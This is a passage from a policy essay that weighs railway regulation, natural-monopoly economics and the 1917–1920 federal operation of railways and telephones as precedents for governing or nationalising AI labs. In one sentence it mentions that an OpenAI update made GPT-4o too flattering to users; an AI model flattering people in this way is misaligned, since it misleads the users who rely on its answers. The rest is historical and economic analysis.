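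Congress could also set the limit itself. A law that applies to every lab needs no agreement between competitors, so it would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

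## Railway regulation and the dispute over whether AI is a natural monopoly

Congress handled the railways differently from Standard Oil, leaving most of the companies whole and in private hands and setting up a commission to police how they treated their customers and, later, what they charged. Some legal scholars want to treat AI companies in roughly the same way. Their argument depends heavily on the claim that in AI, as in railways, a single supplier could serve everybody more cheaply than several could.

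### Why the railways drew public control

A railway company spends most of its money before the first train runs. It buys land, lays track and builds bridges, and it owes interest on all of it however much freight it carries. Adding a wagon to a train that is leaving anyway costs very little. Where two lines joined the same cities, each could gain by accepting any price above that small extra cost, and the other had to match it. The lines between Chicago and the Atlantic coast fought repeated rate wars, at prices too low to cover their debts. In the depression that began in 1893, companies with about a quarter of US track went into receivership, though overbuilding and the depression itself were also causes.

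Many farmers lived near only one railway line and had no other practical way to get their crops to market. Railways charged these "captive shippers" more, commonly even for shorter trips on the same track. To use invented figures, a railway might charge $20 to carry a wagonload of wheat 400 miles from a city where it had a competitor, and $30 from a small town halfway along the route. The railway could argue that it would lose the city's traffic if it charged any more there, and that even $20 helped to pay for the track. Economists partly accept this argument, because a company that charges everyone its marginal cost can never recover its fixed costs. But the farmers couldn't tell whether their $30 included a fair share of the cost of the track or whether the railway was overcharging them because they had no alternative.

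Several midwestern states capped railway rates in the 1870s under pressure from a farmers' movement called the Grange. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses, on the ground that some private businesses affect the public so much that the public may control them. But in the *Wabash* case of 1886, it ruled that states could not regulate rates for journeys that crossed their borders. That left much of the long-distance traffic unregulated until Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act a few months later.

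### Two laws and a breakup

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable rates, publish them and keep to them. It banned secret favours to particular shippers, such as the rebates that Standard Oil had received. It also banned charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line in similar circumstances. It outlawed pooling, the railways' practice of dividing up traffic or revenue to prevent rate wars. A new five-member body, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), heard complaints.

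For almost two decades the Act did more to publicise rates than to control them. The commission could order a railway to stop charging an unreasonable rate, but it had to go to court to enforce the order. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the commission the power to set a replacement rate, so a railway that lost a case could in principle lower its price by a cent and wait for the next complaint. In another case that year, the Court held that competition at the far end of a line could excuse a higher charge for the shorter journey, which removed most of the force of the rule against such charges.

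Meanwhile the railways were combining. In 1901 J. P. Morgan, James J. Hill and their allies put the shares of the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific, which ran roughly parallel lines to the Pacific coast, into a holding company called Northern Securities. President Theodore Roosevelt's government sued under the Sherman Act, and in March 1904 the Supreme Court ruled against the company by five votes to four. The government had to show only that the company had the power to suppress competition between the two lines, not that it had raised rates.

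The breakup divided the railway shares among all of Northern Securities' shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so Hill and Morgan kept large stakes in both railways, which continued to cooperate. The railways merged in 1970 with the approval of the ICC and the Supreme Court. The 1904 ruling mattered more as a precedent. It established that a court could break up a combination built through a holding company, as one did with Standard Oil in 1911, but it did not help farmers who had only one railway to choose from.

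The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate after a complaint and a hearing, a power it had lacked. The railway had to obey unless it persuaded a court to step in, so delay now tended to hurt the railway rather than the shipper. The Act also let the commission prescribe how railways kept their accounts, because it could hardly judge whether a rate was reasonable without that power.

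Another clause stopped railways from carrying most goods that they produced or owned themselves. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) offers this clause as a model for separating cloud companies from AI labs, and describes it as covering goods from any company in which the railway had a stake. The Supreme Court read it more narrowly in 1909, holding that owning shares in a mining company did not by itself bar a railway from carrying that company's goods. An AI version would have to be clearer about whether it covers partial stakes, because Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic without owning it outright.

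### Did the regulator end up protecting the railways?

Modern critics of the ICC usually begin by arguing that the railways captured it. Gabriel Kolko's *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) went further and argued that railway managers had wanted federal control from the start, because it could end the rate wars that their own agreements had failed to end. Some in the industry did see its uses. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition. He expected it to satisfy the public while doing little, and to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged.

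The early record doesn't fit Kolko's theory very well. The 1887 Act banned the pools that many managers wanted to keep. In 1910 Congress let the commission suspend rate increases, and the commission then refused or reduced several that the railways badly wanted.

The evidence from later decades is stronger. When federal wartime operation of the railways ended in 1920, Congress let the commission set minimum rates as well as maximum ones. In 1935 it put interstate trucking under the same commission. A new trucking firm had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object. When the Southern Railway bought larger grain wagons in 1961 and tried to cut its rates by more than half, competing carriers fought the change in a dispute that lasted about four years, and the commission's procedures delayed the cut.

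The economist George Stigler gave a general explanation in 1971. A regulated firm has much to gain or lose from each decision and can send lawyers to every hearing, while each customer has little at stake and mostly stays away. Firms especially value limits on entry, because a subsidy alone would attract new competitors who would soon erode its benefit. Congress removed most of the controls on railways and trucks in 1980 and abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995.

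Safety licensing for AI would also limit entry, so David Sacks's worry about rules that favour the largest labs has a better precedent here than in Standard Oil. Given the experience with the trucking rules, one safeguard would be to base licences only on whether a lab can handle a dangerous model safely, not on whether the public "needs" another lab.

### The test for a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. Then the condition, which economists call subadditivity, is

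C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for any way of dividing the total between two firms. Now suppose that training a model costs $3 billion and serving each customer costs $40 a year. Two firms that split the market would each have to pay for training.

| Customers | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Cost per customer, one firm / two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $7 billion | $10 billion | $70 / $100 |
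| 1 billion | $43 billion | $46 billion | $43 / $46 |

A second firm always adds $3 billion, the cost of training a second model, so this market passes the test for a natural monopoly at any size. But the wasted $3 billion is 43% of total cost in the small market and only 7% in the large one. In the large market, a modest difference in quality or slightly more attention to efficiency could easily make up for it.

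The result can also reverse if the cost of serving each person rises as a firm grows. If one firm serving a billion people had to spend $44 on each, perhaps because it had run out of cheap electricity, its total cost would be $47 billion and two firms would be cheaper.

If the two models are identical, each firm will undercut the other until the price approaches $40, and neither will recover its $3 billion. One of them will probably give up or never enter the market. The railway rate war followed the same pattern, so fierce competition today doesn't rule out a natural monopoly.

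Any product with a fixed cost and a constant cost per copy, including most software and every novel, passes the formal test for natural monopoly. In practice, regulators have to ask how large the duplicated cost is and how long it lasts. McNish (2026), by contrast, argues that economists and regulators defined natural monopoly so narrowly that it became a "unicorn", and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate.

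### The argument that AI passes

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, applied the idea to AI before ChatGPT existed. Training is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost per answer should keep falling as a system gains users. He conceded that software's fixed costs were not very high compared with those of a power plant and grid, which limited the waste from competition. Training costs have since risen sharply. A training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, reportedly cost $10–12 million, and GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

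Narechania and Sitaraman also describe a feedback loop based on data. The first successful product gets the most users, their questions and reactions help improve it, and the improvement attracts more users. Meanwhile, good training data is becoming harder to get as websites charge for it or block its collection. They expect only one or a few foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) to survive in many fields.

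The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra reached a similar conclusion and then partly revised it. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, published in September 2023, they saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier, where GPT-4 had a clear lead. They suggested regulating the leading producers somewhat like utilities, with rules on price, quality and access. A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4 and described the competition as fierce. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 18 months.

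They still thought the market might tip towards monopoly. As frontier models get more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer producers. But the market is growing too, and they could not say whether it would grow faster than costs. They also noted that in many digital platform markets, firms competed intensely and lost heavily for years before most gave up. OpenAI's heavy losses at least resemble that early period.

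Narechania and Sitaraman favor regulating AI before a monopoly is complete, because waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. They draw most of their tools from railway, telephone and electricity law.

- Structural separation would keep a company out of certain businesses altogether. A cloud company could sell computing power but not its own AI models, so it would have no reason to favour them.
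- Non-discrimination duties would let a company stay in both businesses but require it to treat outside customers as well as its own divisions. It might have to publish its prices and serve everyone who can pay them.
- Price regulation would limit what a company charges while allowing it a reasonable return on its investment.
- Common technical standards would make it easier to move an application from one lab's model to another's.
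- Public options, meaning services that the government runs alongside private ones, would give customers somewhere else to go.

They prefer separation to non-discrimination where possible, because a regulator can see much more easily whether a company is in a forbidden business than whether it secretly favours itself. Railway history supports this, since rebates continued for many years after 1887 despite published rates.

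### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the claim that AI is a natural monopoly and most of the remedies proposed for it. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model in the past few years. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, when its researchers had just invented the design behind modern language models. Prices also fell. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model in 2025, and $1.25 for the better GPT-5 that August.

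Goldstein and Salib's main argument is about "fast followers", firms that stay a few months behind the frontier and spend far less. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model for a little over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Critics object that the figure leaves out DeepSeek's research costs. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anybody can now repeat the method.

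They give two reasons to expect fast following to continue. First, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Second, capability grows slowly with computing power. In the scaling study they cite, a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only about 12% higher. Even that small gap could determine whether a model can finish a job.

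If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, a second railway company could have waited a few years, built a parallel line cheaply and competed on price. Duplicating the track would have wasted only a little money.

Their second argument is that user data no longer matters much. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires good problems and good virtual environments, which a lab's engineers can build without any customers. Training too hard on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as when OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also calls the regulators' fears about data overstated.

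Narechania and Sitaraman had expected reinforcement learning to strengthen the data loop, because a system could learn from its work in the real world. The disagreement is about whether systems will learn there or in artificial environments. Artificial environments seem to work well for mathematics and much of programming, but Goldstein and Salib admit that teaching a model an electrician's work might require real homes and real people. A lab whose agents already work inside thousands of companies could also see which tasks they fail at and build environments for those tasks.

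Goldstein and Salib's third argument is that some market power may be useful. Research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize, suggests that firms innovate most when they have enough competition to push them and enough profit to reward them. Patents rest on the same idea. A market in which a frontier lab can charge high prices for a few months, until followers catch up, might be close to the ideal. So even if AI were a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about it for now.

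They particularly oppose utility regulation because they think it would make the government choose the direction of research. They want many companies to make large bets, since experts disagree deeply about what will work. But this argument is mostly against a protected monopoly with regulated prices, and it hardly applies to separation and non-discrimination rules, which are supposed to help competitors.

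A conventional price rule would also fit AI badly in practice. A utility regulator normally lets a company recover the cost of its equipment over the equipment's useful life, which works for a bridge. But if the cost of matching a $3 billion model halves every eight months, a competitor could train an equally good model for $375 million two years later, while the regulated company's customers were still paying for the original.

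### Falling costs and rising costs

Recent evidence supports Goldstein and Salib on competition among the leading AI developers. Korinek and Vipra report that the lead on one popular leaderboard changed at least four times between March and August 2024, as Anthropic and then Google DeepMind overtook OpenAI and OpenAI overtook them in turn. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. This does not look like a settled monopoly, although all these challengers had access to billions of dollars.

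The lag of open-weight models is harder to estimate. Goldstein and Salib put it at about six months. Epoch estimated it at about a year in late 2024 and, using a broader index of capabilities, at around three months in October 2025. Those estimates are now old for this field, and an open-weight model that does well on published tests may do less well at long, messy jobs. Still, customers who can wait a few months for a capability have seldom had to pay the leader's price for it.

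The cost argument is weaker than it looks. Goldstein and Salib stress that the cost of matching an old model halves every eight months, but they also cite Epoch's finding that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months. If today's frontier model costs $1 billion, a follower can match it in eight months for $500 million. Two years from now, the frontier model would cost $8 billion, and matching it eight months later would cost $4 billion. Staying eight months behind costs half as much as leading, but that cost also doubles every eight months. Their railway example assumes that customers would be satisfied with the old track.

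Goldstein and Salib also argue that training is cheap compared with the market. They compare a training run of perhaps $1 billion with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spends on serving its users and its revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On these figures the waste from duplication might be tolerable, but the cost condition can still hold, because one model can serve two firms' customers without a second training run. The $1 billion also leaves out the research, salaries and failed experiments behind the successful run. Goldstein and Salib treat OpenAI's losses mainly as investment in growth, but if a lab must repeat that investment every year to keep up, it is very like a fixed cost.

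The argument about innovation also has a tension in it. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 and keep only 1% as profit. If investors expected that, it is not obvious why they would pay for frontier models that everybody else copies. Perhaps they invest now because they hope for a monopoly, which Goldstein and Salib think will never emerge.

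On balance, the labs do not currently seem to be a natural monopoly like the railways, because their advantages do not last long enough. The case that several will drop out is much stronger than the case that only one will remain.

### Chips, cloud computing and automated research

Goldstein and Salib set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing. They agree that these look more concentrated than the market for models, but take no position on whether that will last. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing.

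The railway comparison seems to fit cloud providers better than AI labs. Data centres take years to build and need large supplies of electricity, and every lab depends on them. Open-weight models do little to reduce this dependence, because somebody still has to provide the computers that run them for millions of people. If the suppliers of computing power kept their market power while the labs lost theirs to competition, much of the profit from AI might go to the suppliers. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, proposes "compute neutrality" and, as a last resort, a nationalised supply of computing power. Even compute neutrality would require a way to decide who gets scarce chips first, because published prices alone cannot settle that.

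Automated AI research could undermine the argument about fast followers. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal model uses it to build the next one sooner. If the leader's research speeds up fivefold, a follower that is still only six months behind lacks two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Customers may then no longer regard its model as a substitute. The leader could also keep its best model to itself, which would make it harder to copy.

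This might not happen. Competitors would be automating their research too, employees and ideas move between labs, and a shortage of chips could slow the leader down. Korinek and Vipra say the loop depends on further progress not becoming too difficult too fast. But the possibility matters for when to regulate, because proof of a permanent lead might come too late to be useful, just as proof of harm would have come too late for Cleveland's refiners.

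### What competition would leave unsettled

If Goldstein and Salib are right, competition will achieve most of the fair-markets aim by giving customers several suppliers and keeping prices close to costs. They do not claim that it will do much else. They favour more public control over AI companies' decisions that put society at risk, and they are "very sympathetic" to concerns about human extinction, but they treat both issues as separate from market power.

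Fast following prevents a monopoly, but it also makes AI harder to contain. Within months, many more companies would have each new capability, and so would anyone with enough computers if a follower released its weights. A regulator would have to watch all of them. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that a concentrated market might give developers less reason to rush and more reason to invest in safety. A policy that keeps prices down can therefore fail to limit the danger, though this hardly justifies creating a monopoly.

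Utility duties can also conflict with containment. A railway has to carry any lawful shipper's freight at the published rate. A lab may have good reasons to refuse a customer who wants help with a cyberattack, or to let a few trusted testers use a new model first. Korinek and Vipra count unequal early access as a competition problem, because OpenAI's chosen partners got GPT-4 before their rivals did. Any non-discrimination rule for AI would need a safety exception, and someone outside the lab would have to check that the lab was not using the exception to favour its partners.

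Whether the public should have authority over AI is also a separate question from whether AI is a natural monopoly. Five labs competing on price could all sell the same surveillance tool to the army, or all refuse to, and competition would give voters no say in either decision.

Competition may reduce the profits a public shareholder would receive. In Goldstein and Salib's example for 2045, the four companies together earn $400 billion a year in a world economy of $672 trillion. If the public owned half of each company, as Sanders proposes for the big labs today, its share would be $200 billion, or about 0.03% of world output. Most of the gains would go to the people and businesses that use AI, or to suppliers with market power of their own, so a government that wanted to spread the gains more widely would have to tax those users and suppliers.

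## Government operation of the railways and telephones, 1917 to 1920

Until the First World War, the federal government controlled what railway companies could charge but left them to run the trains. In December 1917 it took over the running of the railways, which employed more than two million people according to Financial History (2024). Seven months later it took over the telephone networks. It returned the telephones after a year and the railways after 26 months. These are the closest American precedents for taking over the AI labs, because the state took charge of working private networks that the whole economy relied on. Neither was strictly a nationalisation, since the owners kept their shares.

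### Why the railways seized up

The war in Europe sent large amounts of goods to the Atlantic ports well before the United States joined it in April 1917. Trains arrived faster than ships could carry the cargo away, so loaded wagons stood in the yards as makeshift warehouses while shippers elsewhere had no wagons. Financial History reports a shortage of more than 114,000 wagons by the end of 1916. Freight traffic grew by 32% that year, but revenue grew by only 17%. The railway companies blamed the regulator for holding down their rates. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, also blame years of mismanagement.

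The railway presidents formed a Railroads' War Board in April 1917 and promised to run their lines as one system. In *Railroad Administration, U.S*, Claussen attributes the government takeover to the failure of this voluntary scheme. Each company still earned money only on the freight it carried itself, so lending engines to a rival or sending traffic by a rival's emptier line meant giving up revenue. Sharing the revenue would have removed the conflict, but the law banned such pooling.

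Government departments made things worse by marking their own freight as urgent. On part of the Pennsylvania Railroad, about 85% of the freight eventually had priority, so yard crews had little idea what to move first. Priority orders for computing power could fail the same way if every agency with an AI project could issue them.

In early December the Interstate Commerce Commission told Congress that the railways had to operate as one system. Either Congress could suspend the laws against pooling and let the companies unify the railways themselves, or the president could take them over. President Woodrow Wilson chose the second option. The first is much like the labs' request for antitrust protection while they coordinate on safety.

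### How the takeover worked

Wilson's proclamation of 26 December 1917 relied on a clause in a 1916 army spending law that let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of a new Railroad Administration. Company directors and officers were to carry on as usual until McAdoo ordered otherwise, and shareholders could keep receiving their regular dividends.

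The U.S. Congress (1918) settled the terms in the Federal Control Act that March. Each railway could receive a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. If a railway that had averaged $10 million earned $12 million under federal control, the Treasury kept the extra $2 million. If it earned $7 million, the Treasury made up the other $3 million. The guarantees totaled roughly $900 million a year. The government also had to return the property in about as good repair as it found it. A company that disliked its offer could go to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims.

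Burns, in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, describes this as renting the railways. The government suspended the antitrust and pooling rules for them, so McAdoo could send freight by the quickest line, share out engines and repair shops, and cut duplicate passenger trains. A permit system stopped shippers from loading wagons for a port until the port had room to unload them. The Administration also ordered more than 100,000 wagons and 1,930 locomotives to standard designs for $380 million, according to History.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*.

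McAdoo couldn't have staffed the railways from the Treasury. In May 1918 he removed the railway presidents from daily control, but most of the federal managers who replaced them were also railway officers. *Government Will Furnish Equipment* (1917), a newspaper report, said officials were discussing a maximum salary of $10,000, when the presidents of many large lines earned between $50,000 and $150,000. McAdoo cut the top salaries, but his most senior railwaymen still earned several times the proposed maximum.

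He was more generous to the workforce than the companies had been. To avoid strikes, he raised wages several times, extended the eight-hour day to all railway workers and encouraged them to join unions. He also raised rates by 28%, but the increase began only in June 1918, while the first big wage award was backdated to January. Costs kept rising in 1919, but rates did not change. By the end, the Treasury had lost between $900 million and $1.2 billion, depending on what one counts.

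The railways as a whole still took in more than they spent on running the trains, but the Treasury lost money because this surplus fell well short of the income it had guaranteed to the owners.

### Did government operation work?

Accounts of federal control of the railways differ widely. The encyclopedia entry *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* says the railways ran efficiently and prospered from the new investment. Janson and Yoo stress the controversy over rates and the deficit. Walker Hines, who succeeded McAdoo in January 1919, defended the Administration in his *War History of American Railroads* (1928) and attributed most of the loss to wartime prices and the decision not to raise rates again. The historian Albro Martin, in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), traced the trouble to the commission's refusal of rate increases before the war, which had discouraged investment. Railway executives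 complained that federal managers had paid more for less work and neglected the track.

There is fairly good evidence that service improved. The congestion cleared during 1918, and the railways carried slightly more freight that year than in 1917. Some of the recovery would have come with the thaw anyway, because the winter of 1917–18 was exceptionally harsh. But the permit system explains why wagons stopped piling up at ports with no ships, which warmer weather does not.

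The most useful evidence on the losses comes from the summer of 1920, after the companies had regained control. The commission let them raise freight rates by roughly a third, partly to pay for another large wage award, so private managers evidently couldn't cover their costs at the old rates either. Most of the deficit therefore looks like the result of inflation and of the government's choice to hold rates down. McAdoo's wage policy was also a choice, and a private company might have resisted raises harder, at the risk of a wartime strike.

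### The Plumb Plan and the return of the railways

The law required federal control to end within 21 months of the peace. Soon after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress to extend it by five years because he doubted that private owners would make the huge investments the railways needed, as Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts. The railway unions wanted to go further. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed in 1919 that the government buy the railways with public bonds and lease them to a new corporation. The president, the railway officials and the other employees would each choose five of its fifteen directors. After paying its costs and the interest on the bonds, the corporation would divide any surplus equally between the government and the workforce. If the government's share grew large enough, rates would have to come down.

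The Plumb Plan was a serious attempt at public ownership without management by a government department. It would have served two of the four aims, public authority and a public share of the gains, although half of those gains would have gone to railway workers. Giving employees a third of the board and half the surplus also created an obvious risk that they would vote themselves higher wages at the expense of passengers and shippers. Plumb answered that the directors representing the public and the officials could together outvote them, and that workers with a share in the surplus would have a reason to save money.

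Congress never came close to passing it. Opponents called it Bolshevism in a year of large strikes and fear of revolution, and the deficit made permanent ownership look expensive. Shippers, who had paid the higher rates, wanted the stricter commission back in charge of rates. Janson and Yoo note that the companies were in no hurry to regain control, because the Railroad Administration had allowed higher rates than the commission had. Wilson forced a decision by announcing in December 1919 that federal control would end on 1 March 1920.

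The companies got their railways back on favorable terms. Congress guaranteed their income for another six months and agreed to provide more than $530 million. It also allowed them to pool traffic with the commission's approval, so they kept some of the cooperation that the law had forbidden in 1917.

### The Post Office takes the telephones

The case for taking over the telephones was much weaker. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified it, and the network was not in crisis. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had wanted public ownership of the telephones since 1913, and the war gave him a better argument. He and the heads of the army and navy departments warned Congress about spies and a threatened strike by telegraph workers. Wilson promised to use the power only if there was a strike. The House approved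 the measure by 222 votes to 4, and Wilson signed it on 16 July 1918. He used the power six days later, although no strike was under way.

Burleson's department had no experience running a telephone system. On August 1 he told all the companies' officers and employees to carry on as before, and in December he handed operations to a board made up only of industry executives. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, had felt helpless going into his first meeting with Burleson, but he became Burleson's trusted adviser. An AT&T vice-president later testified that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations.

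The contract of October 1918 protected AT&T from nearly every risk. The government would pay AT&T's usual dividend of $8 a share, cover the company's taxes and compensate it for any losses arising from federal control. AT&T also kept the 4.5% fee it charged its local companies.

Burleson also approved charges that AT&T had wanted for years. In August 1918 he introduced an installation fee of $5 to $15, depending on the monthly rate, and called it a way to save scarce labour and materials. He cut it to $3.50 after the armistice but did not abolish it. Long-distance rates rose 20% in January 1919, and he approved higher local rates in March. Janson and Yoo put the combined increases at roughly $50 million. Courts in ten states blocked some of them, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the federal war power overrode state rate regulation.

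The system lost money anyway, and the Treasury paid about $13 million to cover the shortfall. Of this, $9 million went to AT&T, which had waived another $4 million. Nathan Kingsbury, the vice-president who had cleared Burleson of interfering, told Congress that the government "could not get the rates up as soon as the expenses went up". Kingsbury had an interest in blaming low rates, since he wanted to keep the increases, but costs had indeed risen. AT&T's payroll grew from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper doubled between 1914 and 1917. The railways' losses followed the same pattern.

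The same executives ran the telephones before, during and after the takeover. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether officials can run a technical business, but better evidence about what happens when the state takes on a business's risks and leaves its managers in place.

AT&T benefited from this. It got higher prices while Burleson took the blame for them, and it escaped hostile state regulators for a year. The head of Western Union, the telegraph company, had predicted this, telling Vail that the takeover was "your salvation". Burleson believed in a single national system and ordered competing companies to plan mergers, although AT&T had promised the Justice Department in 1913 to stop buying direct competitors. He approved 34 consolidations. AT&T's share of American telephones rose from about half in 1907 to 80% by 1934. Janson and Yoo argue that historians have overlooked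 Burleson's part in this growth.

Burleson probably did help, but 34 mergers were few in a country with thousands of telephone companies. A 1921 law that let telephone companies merge with the commission's approval probably mattered more. Burleson had recommended such a law to Congress in 1919, so his influence may have outlasted his control of the telephones. This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants public control of AI to keep markets fair.

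By mid-1919 few people still supported the takeover. Customers disliked the higher charges, and state regulators resented losing their powers. Telephone operators in New England had gone on strike in April, and Burleson had told them government employees had no right to strike. Railway workers had gained from federal control and wanted to keep it, while telephone and telegraph workers thought they could bargain better with a private company. The government returned the network to its owners at the end of July.

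### Can the state take over people who can leave?

The railways lost very little of their value when the government took control of them. The tracks stayed in place, and the work was mostly routine. A worker who resigned would probably have had to look for another job on a line the government also controlled. The owners got back much the same business after 26 months.

A lab may be far more fragile. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for several years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that coercion could destroy what the government wants to acquire. Labs have no settled recipe for a better model. They depend on a small number of researchers whose knowledge is mostly unwritten and who are often rich enough to resign on principle. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so these researchers could join a competitor. Meta hired leading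 researchers from other labs for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not caught up when jhallard wrote in 2026, which suggests that a good team is hard to reassemble even with a large budget.

The essay describes an imagined dispute in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to do certain military work. Employees deliver the new version but take twice as long, and they begin to document their decisions to protect themselves instead of taking initiative. A few senior safety researchers leave, and their managers spend months reorganising the teams. Investors then worry about political interference, so Anthropic struggles to raise money for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees the debts for that computing power but demands board seats in return, and it ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

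Models also become outdated much faster than locomotives. jhallard expects a seized model to lose its place at the frontier within three months. At the eight-month halving rate that Epoch AI estimates, the cost of matching a $1 billion model would fall to about $105 million over the 26 months that the government held the railways. To stay at the frontier, the state would have to keep producing new models, which depends on the staff.

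This is a strong argument against seizing one lab to stay ahead, but it is weaker against other kinds of takeover. jhallard imagines pressure on a single company, whose employees can leave for a competitor. The railway takeover covered nearly the whole industry. If the US government took over every American lab at once, researchers who wanted to keep building frontier models would have to move abroad or accept the new employer. Some would retire instead, and foreign labs would certainly try to recruit the others.

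The purpose of the takeover matters too. A government that wanted to contain dangerous AI might not mind if the labs slowed down, as long as nobody else kept going at the old speed. jhallard accepts that labs, much like heavy industry, own or control huge amounts of chips, electricity and buildings, which the state could keep even if staff left. If AI systems come to do more of the research themselves, researchers' knowledge may also matter less, though it would be rash to plan a takeover on that assumption now.

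Janson and Yoo draw a similar lesson from the telephones. They think government operation works best where the technology is fairly stable, the risks are well understood, the service needs little new investment and its supporters have realistic expectations. Even the telephone system of 1919 did not fully meet those conditions, since each new telephone needed about $150 of capital and AT&T installed 168,000 in the first three months of that year, at a cost of some $25 million. Frontier AI meets hardly any of those conditions. The evidence from 1918 is thin, though, because one year of government operation under the industry's own managers showed little about how the state would handle a change in technology.

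The Plumb Plan may be more relevant to AI labs than it was to railways. It promised employees board seats and a share of the surplus. The same offer would give lab staff a reason to stay, which would address the main weakness that jhallard identifies. It might not be enough to keep researchers who object to military work, and a board on which staff held a third of the votes might be slow to stop a risky project that they were proud of.

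### What would carry over to AI

The war gave the government an opportunity to take over both industries, but only the railways had a crisis that federal control could relieve. A government takeover of the AI labs would probably also follow a shock, such as a serious cyberattack or a foreign breakthrough, and officials who already favoured public ownership could use that shock to pursue it, as Burleson used the war. Congress had given Wilson the power over railways sixteen months before he used it. Whether a president has comparable power over the labs today is a separate legal question.

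Compensation would be harder to set for labs than for railways. A payment based on three years of past operating income would give OpenAI nothing, because it has been making large losses. The 1918 Act allowed a different sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the usual formula unfair, but for AI companies that exception would become the norm. Their shareholders have paid for profits they expect many years from now, and a court would have to decide how much the public should pay them for those expected profits.

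Renting does let the government avoid paying the whole price at once. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a document in Wilson's papers from the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library, valued the Bell System's property at about $1.2 billion. It treated the expense as only a provisional objection to keeping the property, because the government could continue making annual payments. OpenAI alone is now raising money at a valuation about a thousand times as large, though the dollar has lost most of its value since 1918.

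The state would also need the existing managers, as McAdoo and Burleson did. Relying on them is tolerable when the aim is to move freight, but it is a serious problem when the aim is to contain danger. The people whose judgement the government distrusted would still make the technical decisions, and the Treasury would cover their losses. A takeover for safety would need inspectors who understood the work and did not report to the lab's executives, and Burleson had no such inspectors.

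Investors would press the government to return the business, and so would customers if prices rose or service got worse. In 1918 the law also set a limit, because Congress had tied both takeovers to the war. A takeover meant to contain dangerous AI would have no armistice to end it, so unless Congress set an end date, officials could always say that the danger remained.

Security worries can also change who gets a business back. The navy had taken over American radio in 1917 and wanted to keep it. Congress refused, but the navy considered the largest company, American Marconi, to be under British control and would not accept returning it to its old owners. It approached General Electric, which set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). American Marconi then transferred its assets to RCA in exchange for shares. RCA's charter allowed only American citizens as directors and limited foreigners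 to 20% of the stock. A government that gave back an AI lab might well insist on similar conditions, especially if foreign investors had owned a large part of it.

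## The atomic bomb and proposals for a single government AI project

The US government took over the railways and telephones from private businesses and later gave them back, but atomic energy was a government business from the start. During the Second World War the government secretly paid for an entire new industry, and in 1946 Congress made it illegal for anyone else to own the important parts. Most people who want to merge the AI labs into one state programme have this history in mind, and they often call such a programme a Manhattan Project for AI.

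### How the government built the bomb

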